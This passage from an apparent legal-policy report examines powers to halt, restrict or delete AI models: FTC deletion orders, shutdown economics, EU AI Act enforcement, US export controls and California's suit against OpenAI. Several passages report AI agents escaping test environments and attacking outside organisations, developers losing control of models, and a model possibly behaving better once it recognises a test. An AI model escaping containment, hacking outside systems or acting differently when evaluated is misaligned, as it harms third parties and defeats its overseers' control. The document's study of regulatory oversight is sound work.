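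Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used its customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The FTC alleged that the company switched on face recognition automatically for most users and kept photos from closed accounts after promising to delete them. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, required Everalbum to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. Read literally, the order would require destroying a model developed with even one user's photo. Commissioner Rohit Chopra said the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", in a statement quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*.

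The 2022 case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo concerned a weight-management app marketed to children as young as eight. The companies had collected children's data without the parental notice and consent that federal law requires. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc. Agree*.

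Rite Aid's case is closer to misaligned behaviour because it concerned what the system did. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters, and false matches led staff to follow or accuse innocent customers. In 2023, the FTC charged Rite Aid with failing to take reasonable measures to prevent this harm. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any models derived from them. Even after the ban, Rite Aid would have to stop using any such system whose risks it could not control. The company closed its last stores in 2025, so that condition will not be tested.

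| Order | Legal ground | What the company had to destroy | Deadline and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Deceptive practices | Face data made without consent, and models trained on users' biometric data | 90 days, sworn statement |
| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Children's online privacy law | Children's data collected without parental consent, and models trained on it | 90 days, sworn statement |
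| Rite Aid, 2023 | Unfair practices and breach of a 2010 order | Customer images, and models derived from them | 45 days, sworn statement |
| Alipay, 2025 | South Korea's data protection law | A model that scored users' ability to pay | Not announced |

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay to destroy a model it had built with data from the payment company Kakao Pay. The model predicted whether customers had enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store. PIPC (2025) found that Kakao Pay had sent Alipay data on about 40 million users without their consent. The commission also fined Kakao Pay and Apple.

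American policy has moved away from forced deletion. In March 2026, the FTC settled with the dating company OkCupid over its sharing of users' data without requiring any deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though all options remained available. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had already told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (Hogan Lovells, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*).

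These orders are weak precedents for deleting a misaligned model. All but Rite Aid's depend on how the company obtained its data, and a developer can train a dangerous model on data it obtained lawfully. All three American orders were settlements, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could have forced deletion on a company that resisted. Copyright law has a destruction remedy, which *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) argues could reach models capable of producing infringing copies, but misaligned behaviour doesn't necessarily infringe copyright. A legislature that wants regulators to be able to order the deletion of dangerous models should give them that power by statute.

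### Checking that a model is gone

The FTC relied mainly on Everalbum's word to confirm the deletions. A year after the order, the company, by then renamed Paravision, filed a compliance report. It addressed the deletions in one sentence, saying that it had submitted its sworn statements on time. The FTC could ask for records and interview willing employees, but the order did not require an outside expert to search the company's servers.

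The threat of a perjury prosecution may deter false statements, but it does not help anyone detect them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot readily confirm a deletion, because a company can copy weights quickly and further training can make a derivative model hard to recognise. In the OkCupid case, for example, Clarifai, an AI company that had received nearly three million of the dating site's photos in 2014, said in April 2026 that it had deleted them and any models trained on them. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), the company did not say how long it had used the models, and it is unknown whether derivatives survive elsewhere.

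An AI regulator should require developers to keep a register of every copy and derivative of each model before anything goes wrong. An examiner could then compare the register with cloud providers' records and interview the engineers who handled the files. These checks would miss a carefully hidden copy, but they would provide much better evidence of deletion than a sworn statement.

A developer may not always have to destroy the whole model. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes training separate sub-models on different parts of the data, so that the developer can later remove one part by dropping its sub-model. Other methods only approximate removal, and someone has to measure how well they worked. Both approaches suit a regulator who knows which data was unlawful. If a model deceives its overseers, investigators may not know which training data was responsible, if any was.

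The same uncertainty limits what full deletion can achieve. Paravision stayed in business and said it had not used Ever users' data to train the technology it sold. That solved the legal problem, which was the source of the photos. But a developer that deleted a misaligned model could reproduce the fault by repeating its training method, so the deletion order should also restrict retraining until the developer has changed the method and an examiner has tested the result.

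### Whether the ultimate threat makes smaller orders work

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that companies cooperate with mild measures when the regulator can escalate to severe ones. The case for model deletion also relies on the threat of a severe penalty. *Position* (2026) argues that if a company can pay a manageable penalty and keep the model it built from misappropriated data, breaking the law becomes a rational strategy. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) says the FTC's deletion orders threatened companies with the loss of a vital asset, when they had previously risked only fairly small fines.

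The threat has to be believable, however. Suppose managers see a one-in-a-thousand chance that defying an order will lead to the dissolution of a company worth $500 billion. The expected loss is $500 million, the same as from a 50 percent chance of losing a model worth $1 billion. But the first threat has no effect if managers decide that no judge would dissolve the company, and the NRA ruling gives them some reason to think so. Ayres and Braithwaite recommended a range of intermediate sanctions because a regulator with only a drastic one will rarely use it.

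The successful dissolutions do little to answer this objection, because neither Backpage nor the Trump Foundation was still running a service that many people depended on, as a leading AI developer would be. Federal authorities had already shut down Backpage, a website that had repeatedly carried advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation, when Delaware cancelled its legal registrations. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) describes the remedy as rare and reserved for severe and continual crimes.

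Dissolution is more believable as a punishment for defying a court. Under the Delaware Code's *Failure of corporation to obey writ of mandamus* (2023), if a corporation disobeys a peremptory writ of mandamus (a final court command) for 30 days, a party to the case can ask the attorney general to begin forfeiture proceedings. An AI law could similarly reserve dissolution for developers that keep running a model after being ordered to halt it, or that repeatedly lie about it. For other violations, the regulator needs sanctions it would be willing to use, such as restricting a single model and, if that fails, ordering its deletion. Deletion will lose its deterrent value if the FTC continues to settle cases without requiring it.

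### Deleting a model and keeping the evidence

A deletion order can destroy the best evidence of why a model misbehaved. Logs record what the model did, but investigators need the weights to run it again, vary the circumstances and examine its internal workings. Everalbum had 90 days to comply with its deletion order, which is short for such work, since the Boeing 787 battery investigation took almost two years.

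Everalbum's order partly addressed the problem by letting the company keep material that a government agency requested or the law required, including evidence for pending litigation, as long as it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once the obligation ended, the company had 30 days to delete the material and confirm the deletion under oath. But the order did not itself require the company to keep the model for an investigation. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully specified what a company must preserve. The AI Kill Switch Act does address preserving model weights.

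A developer may also want to delete a model to get rid of embarrassing evidence. Prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen over this kind of destruction, but a developer could present deleting a dangerous model as responsible behaviour. A duty to preserve the model should therefore begin as soon as the developer learns of a serious incident. It should apply even if the developer abandons the model voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it decided not to resume one training run.

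The best argument for early deletion is that a preserved model remains dangerous. FirstEnergy could keep the damaged parts from Davis-Besse without much risk, but anyone who stole a copy of a model's weights could run the model. If the model contains personal data, keeping it also prolongs the harm to the people whose privacy the order was supposed to protect.

Banning use of a model and storing it securely is usually a better first step than deleting it. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* observes that destroying an infringing model adds little to a permanent injunction "except for irreversibility". While the facts are still in dispute, irreversibility is mostly a disadvantage, because the developer may win its appeal or investigators may think of a new test to run on the model. The regulator could have an independent custodian hold an encrypted copy offline, along with the training data, code,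 logs and earlier versions of the model. No single organisation should hold all the keys. The regulator could order deletion once the investigation and any appeals have ended. If nobody can store the model securely, and its theft could cause a catastrophe, the regulator should delete the weights sooner and keep whatever other evidence is safe to keep.

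## Studies of what shutdowns cost and prevent

Storing a halted model instead of deleting it keeps the halt reversible, but people who depended on the model lose access to its services in the meantime. Economists have measured similar losses for medicines and electricity. They have been less successful at measuring the accidents that halts prevent, so published figures probably make halts look worse than they are.

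### Drug shortages

People often blame FDA's factory inspections for drug shortages. FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019) examined 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. Manufacturing or quality problems preceded 62 percent of the shortages, a rise in demand 12 percent, natural disasters 5 percent and discontinued products 3 percent. The cause of the other 18 percent was unknown.

The 62 percent includes production lines that broke down and companies that found contamination and stopped voluntarily, so it doesn't measure how many shortages FDA caused. FDA staff classified the causes, and the agency has an interest in the answer. GAO found in 2016 that shortages of certain injectable drugs were more likely when a factory making them had received an FDA warning letter. FDA's enforcement could explain this, but so could poor management, since a badly run factory attracts warning letters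 and also breaks down.

FDA's economists compared the 163 shortage drugs with similar drugs that stayed available, and attributed much of the problem to low profits. Before going into shortage, 86 of the 163 had seen revenue fall by 12.9 percent a year, against 3.3 percent for the comparison group, and their prices had been falling while the others' rose. A company has little reason to replace ageing equipment for a drug like that. If this is right, an inspector who stops production is sometimes only bringing forward a breakdown, and it would be wrong to say the halt caused the whole shortage. But the other 77 drugs did not show the same decline, so low profits are at best part of the explanation.

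Supplies recovered slowly. Other suppliers or new production replaced at least half of the missing quantity for only 42 percent of the drugs, and sales returned to their old level within a year for only 30 percent. Lack of permission to sell was not the main reason, since in June 2019 companies were not marketing 61 percent of the generic versions that FDA had approved. A regulator who counted approved suppliers would therefore have badly overestimated how easily patients could switch. Counting rival AI models without checking whether their providers have enough servers to take on new customers would be a similar mistake.

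The effect on patients is harder to measure. The FDA thinks earlier estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the national cost may be far too low. During the 2022 infant formula shortage, which followed Abbott's closure of its Sturgis factory, the retail-data firm Datasembly reported that 43 percent of formula products were out of stock in the week ending 8 May. That figure doesn't measure how many infants went without formula, and it doesn't separate the effect of the closure from pandemic supply problems and panic buying.

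### Reactor closures and dirtier substitutes

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, stopped its two nuclear plants, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah, in 1985. NRC inspectors had found 652 violations at Browns Ferry in four years, and an outside review had concluded that operators at Sequoyah could not safely shut down the reactors in an accident. Sequoyah stayed closed for more than three years and Browns Ferry for about five.

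*Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, 2014) compared the 18 months before the closures with the 18 months after. Coal plants replaced the lost nuclear power almost unit for unit, so electricity users hardly noticed. The Paradise plant in Kentucky supplied about a quarter of the replacement power, and the air in its county became dirtier. Babies born there weighed on average 134 grams less than expected from the trend near coal plants whose output had barely changed. The average before the closures was about 3,270 grams.

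That estimate depends on a single county. Pollution rose by a similar amount near another coal plant, Cumberland, without a clear effect on births. Severnini suggests that the particles do harm only above a certain concentration, and that only Paradise's county exceeded it. That may be right, or something else may have changed around Paradise at the same time. The effect is at least twice as large as earlier research on air pollution would predict.

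Severnini argues that suspending nuclear power may bring fewer benefits than the public believes. But the study does not estimate how likely an accident was at either plant, so even if its estimate is right, it covers only one side of the decision. Given what the inspectors and the outside review had found, the risk of an accident may have been considerable.

Research on Japan has the same limitation. Japan closed its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and electricity became more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that people then used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident itself. But the closures could only prevent later accidents, so to judge them, one would need to know how likely another accident was and how many people it would have killed.

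Some of the deaths in Japan may have resulted from how the government handled the shortfall. It launched campaigns to save electricity, with targets that varied by region and over time. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) uses those differences to show that the campaigns increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. The government could have kept the reactors closed and still urged people to cool their homes during heatwaves. An AI regulator should likewise tell hospitals and other essential users what to do during a halt.

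### Whether the threat of closure makes mines safer

The best evidence on the benefits of halts comes from mining, because the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) must inspect every American mine at least twice a year and keeps detailed records. In 1976, explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three inspectors. The operator had repeatedly corrected violations and then let them recur. Congress responded with a sanction for mines that show a "pattern of violations". If MSHA finds a serious violation within 90 days of notifying a mine that it has such a pattern, it closes the affected area until the operator fixes the violation. It does the same for each further serious violation.

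MSHA's regulations required it to send a warning before using this power, and a 2010 audit found that it had never successfully imposed the sanction in 32 years. On 5 April that year, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2010) noted that a computer error had kept the mine off MSHA's list of potential pattern violators. Dangerous methane had forced three short evacuations in the months before the explosion, which may have protected the miners at the time but did not make the mine safe.

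The available figures therefore mostly concern warnings. MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013) reports that the agency warned 62 mines between June 2007 and September 2009. At the next review, 94 percent of the mines still operating had cut their rate of serious violations by at least 30 percent. Injuries fell by about 30 percent in the first year. But 13 of the 62 mines later deteriorated enough to qualify for a second warning.

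MSHA had no control group to compare these results with. It chose mines with unusually bad recent records, and a bad year is partly bad luck, so many of them would have improved without a warning. Chance may also explain the apparent relapse. MSHA was disappointed that injuries rose in the second year at 19 of the 49 mines with enough data, but if safety had stayed the same, chance alone would have made injuries rise at almost half of them.

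Comparing the warned mines with ordinary ones would create the opposite bias. A warning could make a very dangerous mine safer and still leave it with more accidents than average. The same problem affects the later figures in ISHN's *Enhanced enforcement is working, says MSHA chief*, where the agency credits its pattern-of-violations initiative with a 43 percent fall in the rate of injuries that made miners miss work.

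*Regulation Enforcement* (Gmeiner and Gmeiner, 2022) makes a better comparison. MSHA had been missing some of the inspections the law required, and in October 2007 it promised to complete them all. Some of its local offices increased inspections much more than others, and accidents fell only at mines under those offices, by about 40 percent at surface mines and 20 percent at underground mines. MSHA had also raised its fines that April, but the higher fines had no detectable effect before the extra inspections began. This is good evidence that supervision can prevent accidents, but it does not show how much closures contribute. Inspectors can close part of a mine if the operator does not fix a violation in time, so extra inspections also make closure a more immediate threat.

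Other estimates are less encouraging. Yorio, Willmer and Haight (2014), in *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management*, found that stronger enforcement predicted falls in injuries ranging from negligible to 18 percent. They also found that the type of violation inspectors pursued may matter more than the number of citations or the size of the fines.

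*Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) studied coal mines that MSHA had cited for "flagrant" violations, with fines of up to $220,000. Injuries fell by 20 percent and productivity by 6 percent, and the lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. However, mine enforcement is also meant to prevent explosions, and a small reduction in that risk could make the total benefits greater than the lost output.

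### Counting disasters that did not happen

Rare disasters are almost impossible to study in this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 62 dangerous mines each have a 1 percent chance of a disaster every year, and that closure orders halve it. The chance of a year with no disaster at any of the mines would be 73 percent with the orders and 54 percent without them. One year without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that the orders worked, and researchers would need decades of data to be confident.

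There are far fewer leading AI developers than dangerous mines, so a statistical study of AI halts may never be possible. Regulators can partly make up for this by recording a forecast before they act. For example, the FAA's internal estimate that the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes gives some idea of what the later grounding prevented, though nobody can check it directly.

If a custodian has preserved the halted AI model, investigators can run it in isolation on a sample of the tasks it would have received and count how often it misbehaves. They could then run the repaired model on the same tasks. This test would miss harm that depends on real people and systems responding to the model, and the model might behave better if it recognised the test. But the two runs would still be much more comparable than two different mines, or the same mine in two different years.

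### When a halt is worth its cost

A regulator that cannot wait for better statistics can still calculate how likely a danger must be to justify a halt. MSHA's figures allow a rough calculation for mines. The agency expected a mine under the pattern sanction to lose five days of production, worth about $755,000, and it valued each death avoided at $8.7 million. At those values, a closure would justify its cost if it had about a 9 percent chance of preventing one death, or a 0.3 percent chance of preventing a disaster as deadly as Upper Big Branch. The true thresholds are probably lower, since a mine can often sell the coal later.

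Suppose, using invented figures, that halting an AI model costs its users $20 million a day and the investigation takes 30 days, for a total of $600 million. If the model is dangerous, leaving it running for those 30 days would do $6 billion of harm. Users bear the cost of the halt either way, so the halt breaks even when the probability of danger is $600 million divided by $6 billion, or 10 percent. The earlier formula, *C*/(*C* + *H*), gives about 9 percent because it includes the cost of the halt only if the model is safe.

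Now suppose that users can switch to an older model that gives them 90 percent of the value. The halt then costs them only $60 million, and the break-even probability falls to 1 percent. But the older model's mistakes could harm other people, as the smoke from TVA's coal plants may have done. The older model could also have the same fault, especially if the developer trained both models the same way, in which case switching would prevent less harm.

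| Invented case | Cost of a 30-day halt | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | $600 million | $6 billion | 10% |
| Good substitute | $60 million | $6 billion | 1% |
| Substitute that does $60 million of harm itself | $120 million | $6 billion | 2% |
| Substitute with a 50 percent chance of sharing the fault | $60 million | $3 billion on average | 2% |

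A quicker investigation does not always lower the threshold for ordering a halt. If the harm would build up steadily, halving the length of a halt halves both its cost and the harm it prevents. If the harm would come suddenly in the first few days, as when a model breaks into a power grid, a short halt prevents nearly all of it and costs much less than a long one. This supports allowing a short halt on weak evidence, provided that investigators can learn enough in that time to decide whether to extend it.

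If customers move to a competitor, most of the developer's lost revenue should not count toward the cost of a halt, because the competitor gains it. This helps explain why a developer may fight a halt that costs the public very little. A regulator should therefore ask users, as well as the developer, how much a halt would cost them.

The fallback has to work on the day of the halt, so developers of widely used models should keep an earlier version running with enough spare capacity, and hospitals and utilities should practise switching to it. For essential services, the fallback should preferably be another developer's model or a procedure that staff can carry out without AI. The main argument against requiring spare capacity for every service is its cost, which would be hard to justify for a chatbot that writes birthday messages.

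If some users have no fallback, the regulator needs stronger evidence or a narrower order. It could disable only the dangerous function, or give essential users time to switch, as the health secretary did with phenformin. An order that cuts off everyone at once, as happened with Fable 5, is much harder to justify in such cases.

A good substitute also makes it less important for experts to agree. If their estimates of the danger in the invented example ranged from 3 to 30 percent and no substitute were available, the regulator could not tell whether a halt was worthwhile, because the danger would have to exceed 10 percent to justify one. With any of the substitutes in the table, even the 3 percent estimate would justify a halt.

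## Powers over AI that are already in force

A regulator that decides a halt is justified still needs a law that lets it order one. The European Union has a law written for AI models, while American officials have to adapt laws on exports, defence production, unfair business practices and public nuisance, which legislators wrote for other problems.

### The EU's power over models

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, from an AI system, a product that someone builds on a model. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. National authorities handle most AI systems. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over models on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

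Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request risk reduction only if a formal evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which is roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. "Substantiated" suggests evidence that others could check, but a concern can fall well short of proof that harm is more likely than not.

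That test applies only to risk reduction. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Commission needs less evidence to take a model off the market than to have it repaired. But EU courts require public authorities to act proportionately, so they would probably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for a repair.

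The Commission can fine a developer that refuses its request up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million, which might still be less than the revenue from a leading model.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can trigger an evaluation under the Commission's *Article 90*. The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

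### How the Commission can use it

The European Commission set out the detailed procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the servers that run it, and any other access the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could record the test questions and train the model to answer them well.

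The Commission chooses the outside experts itself. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer, or with any other AI provider, in at least the previous 12 months. Both rules are stricter than those in Abbott's decree, but a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, without an evaluation and before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and if it makes a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. A prima facie finding is one that the evidence supports at first sight, before the developer has had a full chance to rebut it.

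A developer could challenge this power in court. Under EU law, the Commission's implementing rules may fill in the details of an act but not add to it. The Commission adopted these rules under articles that cover how it runs evaluations and what safeguards apply before a fine, and neither subject obviously includes emergency bans. For online platforms, legislators wrote the interim power into the Digital Services Act and required every interim order to last for a specified period. The implementing rules for AI have no such limit. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so the rules only change when it can do so. That reply has some force, but Article 93 lets the Commission request restrictions, not order them as the implementing rules do.

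The ordinary procedure is slower. A developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding, much like a consent decree but without a judge. It can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments or the risk changes significantly.

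Neither the Act nor the regulation specifies what a developer must show before a withdrawn model can return. The Commission could put conditions in its decision, but it would have to invent them for each case.

### The research exemption and the first inquiries

It is much less certain that the Act covers the summer 2026 incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations. The Act does not apply to models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts testing before a model goes on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Both exemptions appear in activeMind.legal's *Article 2*.

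Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers who doubt the Act's reach rely on these exemptions. Although the agents reached real systems, the incidents probably do not fall within the exception for real-world testing. The Act defines such testing as a trial planned to gather data, so an accidental escape does not qualify.

Pistillo (2025) makes a more promising argument in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. He works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He argues that the Act probably doesn't cover research and testing before a company starts using a model internally, but does cover later internal use unless the model serves only scientific research. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, supports him by keeping other AI systems under the Act even when they are used for research. On this view,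 a model that helps a company's researchers and also writes its commercial software would not be exempt.

However, putting a system into service for one's own use counts only if the use is "in the Union", and the employees of American developers mostly work elsewhere. The Commission may do better with a duty that Pistillo also discusses. Developers whose models the Act covers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the inquiries similarly told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

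Two articles in Lawfare, an American legal journal, also support a wide reading, at least in part. Andrš (*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume that models they never release fall outside the Act. Herbosch (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026) considers the Hugging Face attack reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

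The EU said in September that its existing rules were enough, even after Google had disclosed a similar incident (Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In October, the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered inadequate and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests under the Act covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that it might open formal proceedings that month or in January.

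Even if the Commission wins the argument about research, its order would apply only to the European market. The Commission could threaten to keep OpenAI's next model out of Europe until the company improved its test environments, which would be a strong incentive, but it could not directly stop a test in California.

### National authorities and personal data

National authorities in the EU can stop AI systems under the European Commission's *Article 79*. An authority with "sufficient reason" to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether it complies with the AI Act. If not, the authority gives the operator at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the operator fails to act, the authority must provisionally ban or restrict it. Other EU countries and the Commission normally have three months to object to the ban or restriction,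 or 30 days if the case involves a practice the Act prohibits outright.

Data-protection law offers a faster route. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national authority ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Such a ban can shut down a chatbot, because chatbots process what their users type. Italy used data-protection law against ChatGPT in 2023. A company with a European headquarters normally answers to the authority in that country. In an urgent case, another country's authority can immediately impose measures on its own territory that last up to three months. The AI Act leaves these powers intact.

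The GDPR is poorly suited to dealing with most misaligned behaviour, since an agent can sabotage a power grid without processing anyone's personal data. An authority would have to find a data-protection violation, and the developer could resume service by correcting it, even if the model could still deceive its overseers.

### Export controls as an off switch

The US government's quickest existing tool is a letter from the Commerce Department. American export rules require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad, or to show them to foreign nationals inside the United States. They also require one for items that Commerce has not listed individually if the exporter knows they will be put to certain uses, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction.

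The US Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular transaction needs a licence, without first publishing a general rule. In August 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that the government had imposed a licence requirement on sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and Russia, with immediate effect. Officials were worried about who would use the chips, not that Nvidia had broken a rule or that the chips had malfunctioned.

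The same method can switch off an AI model if the developer cannot tell which of its users are foreign, as happened with Claude Fable 5. Commerce needs to judge only that the export creates an unacceptable security risk, and can act without finding that the model is defective or that the developer was careless.

A letter therefore does not have to identify a fault, require an investigation or set a test for restart, which are most of what a halt for misaligned behaviour needs. The developer can apply for a licence, and Commerce's rules require a decision within 90 days, although that period pauses in several circumstances. But the application concerns who may receive the technology, so a developer could fix the fault and still be refused, or get a licence without fixing anything. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so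 a developer that sued would have to argue that the order was unconstitutional or beyond Commerce's powers.

The scope is also wrong, because a developer that could verify nationality could keep a deceptive model available to Americans, and its American staff could keep using it internally.

### Defence production and unfair business practices

The Defense Production Act lets the president direct American industry for national defence, which Congress has defined broadly enough to include cyberattacks and other emergencies. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, including safety tests. The Institute for Law & AI describes a more aggressive use, in which the government could order a developer that did not meet its conditions to prioritize work other than dangerous models, or could direct scarce chips to developers that met them.

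The institute considered this unlikely, because it would be unprecedented and no president had used the power to allocate resources since the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used the Act to get more masks and ventilators, not to stop companies making things. The Act is also temporary. Its 2019 renewal ran until September 2025, so any power to halt AI based on it would depend on Congress continuing to renew it.

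The FTC can sue over a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits do not outweigh the injury. Selling a model that the company knew to be uncontrollable might meet that test. If the company also made misleading claims about the model's safety, the FTC could more easily prove deception.

The FTC cannot order an immediate halt itself, but it can start an administrative case, which requires a hearing, or ask a federal judge for an injunction. It has an advantage over the labour board in the *Starbucks* case when seeking an injunction, because its statute specifically tells the judge to weigh the equities and the agency's likelihood of success. The FTC can therefore argue that Congress replaced the ordinary test, which requires proof of irreparable harm. But it must still show a violation of consumer law, and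 a model that attacks a company with no relationship to the developer may not have injured anyone who counts as a consumer.

### State laws on frontier models

Three states have laws specifically for the most advanced models, and all three rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. As Pistillo points out, the law also expressly requires them to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and the EU's Act does not. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no one the power to order a model shut down.

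New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that prohibition. Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

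These laws can still help officials stop a model indirectly. An incident report could give an attorney general the facts needed for an injunction under another law, and an audit could show that a company's published safety framework was untrue. But a state that received an alarming report under SB 53 would need a different statute to act on the danger.

### A safety committee inside OpenAI

California and Delaware obtained something closer to a halting power by negotiation. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and attorneys general supervise charities, so the company needed both states not to object when it wanted to reorganise its business in 2025. They agreed that October in return for safety commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, describes California's agreement as binding.

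The non-profit kept control of the business and can appoint and remove its directors. Those directors must consider the non-profit's mission and disregard shareholders' profits when they decide safety and security matters. The non-profit's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The power to act even then is valuable because thresholds cover only dangers that someone anticipated.

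The committee is still part of OpenAI. Its members can learn about a problem before a regulator does and do not have to prove anything to a judge, but they may be reluctant to stop a product that their colleagues have spent months preparing. The attorneys general did not themselves gain the power to stop a release.

A power to block releases would also have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, because the models involved were experimental. An agreement to address that danger would need to cover training and testing as well.

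### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

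The state relies on two general laws. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) identifies one of those policies as the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring.

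The second claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. A court can order the responsible party to end the nuisance. Governments have used this centuries-old doctrine against polluters and, more recently, makers of lead paint and opioids.

The nuisance claim matters more for halting a model, because an order to abate a nuisance would have to deal with the danger itself. If OpenAI's only wrong was to mislead people about its safeguards, it could in principle comply by correcting its statements. The nuisance claim is also harder to win. OpenAI can argue that the attack is over and that Hugging Face is one company, not a considerable part of the public. The state responds that later incidents reached other targets, including foreign government databases holding health information, and that any computer connected to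 the internet remains at risk. If the state can prove those incidents, that seems a good answer to the objection that the attack is over. Its answer to the objection that only one company was affected is more doubtful, since courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends beyond land and physical pollution.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with a subpoena Bonta served on 30 September. OpenAI allegedly supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A group of other state attorneys general had also demanded information from OpenAI and warned that it might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

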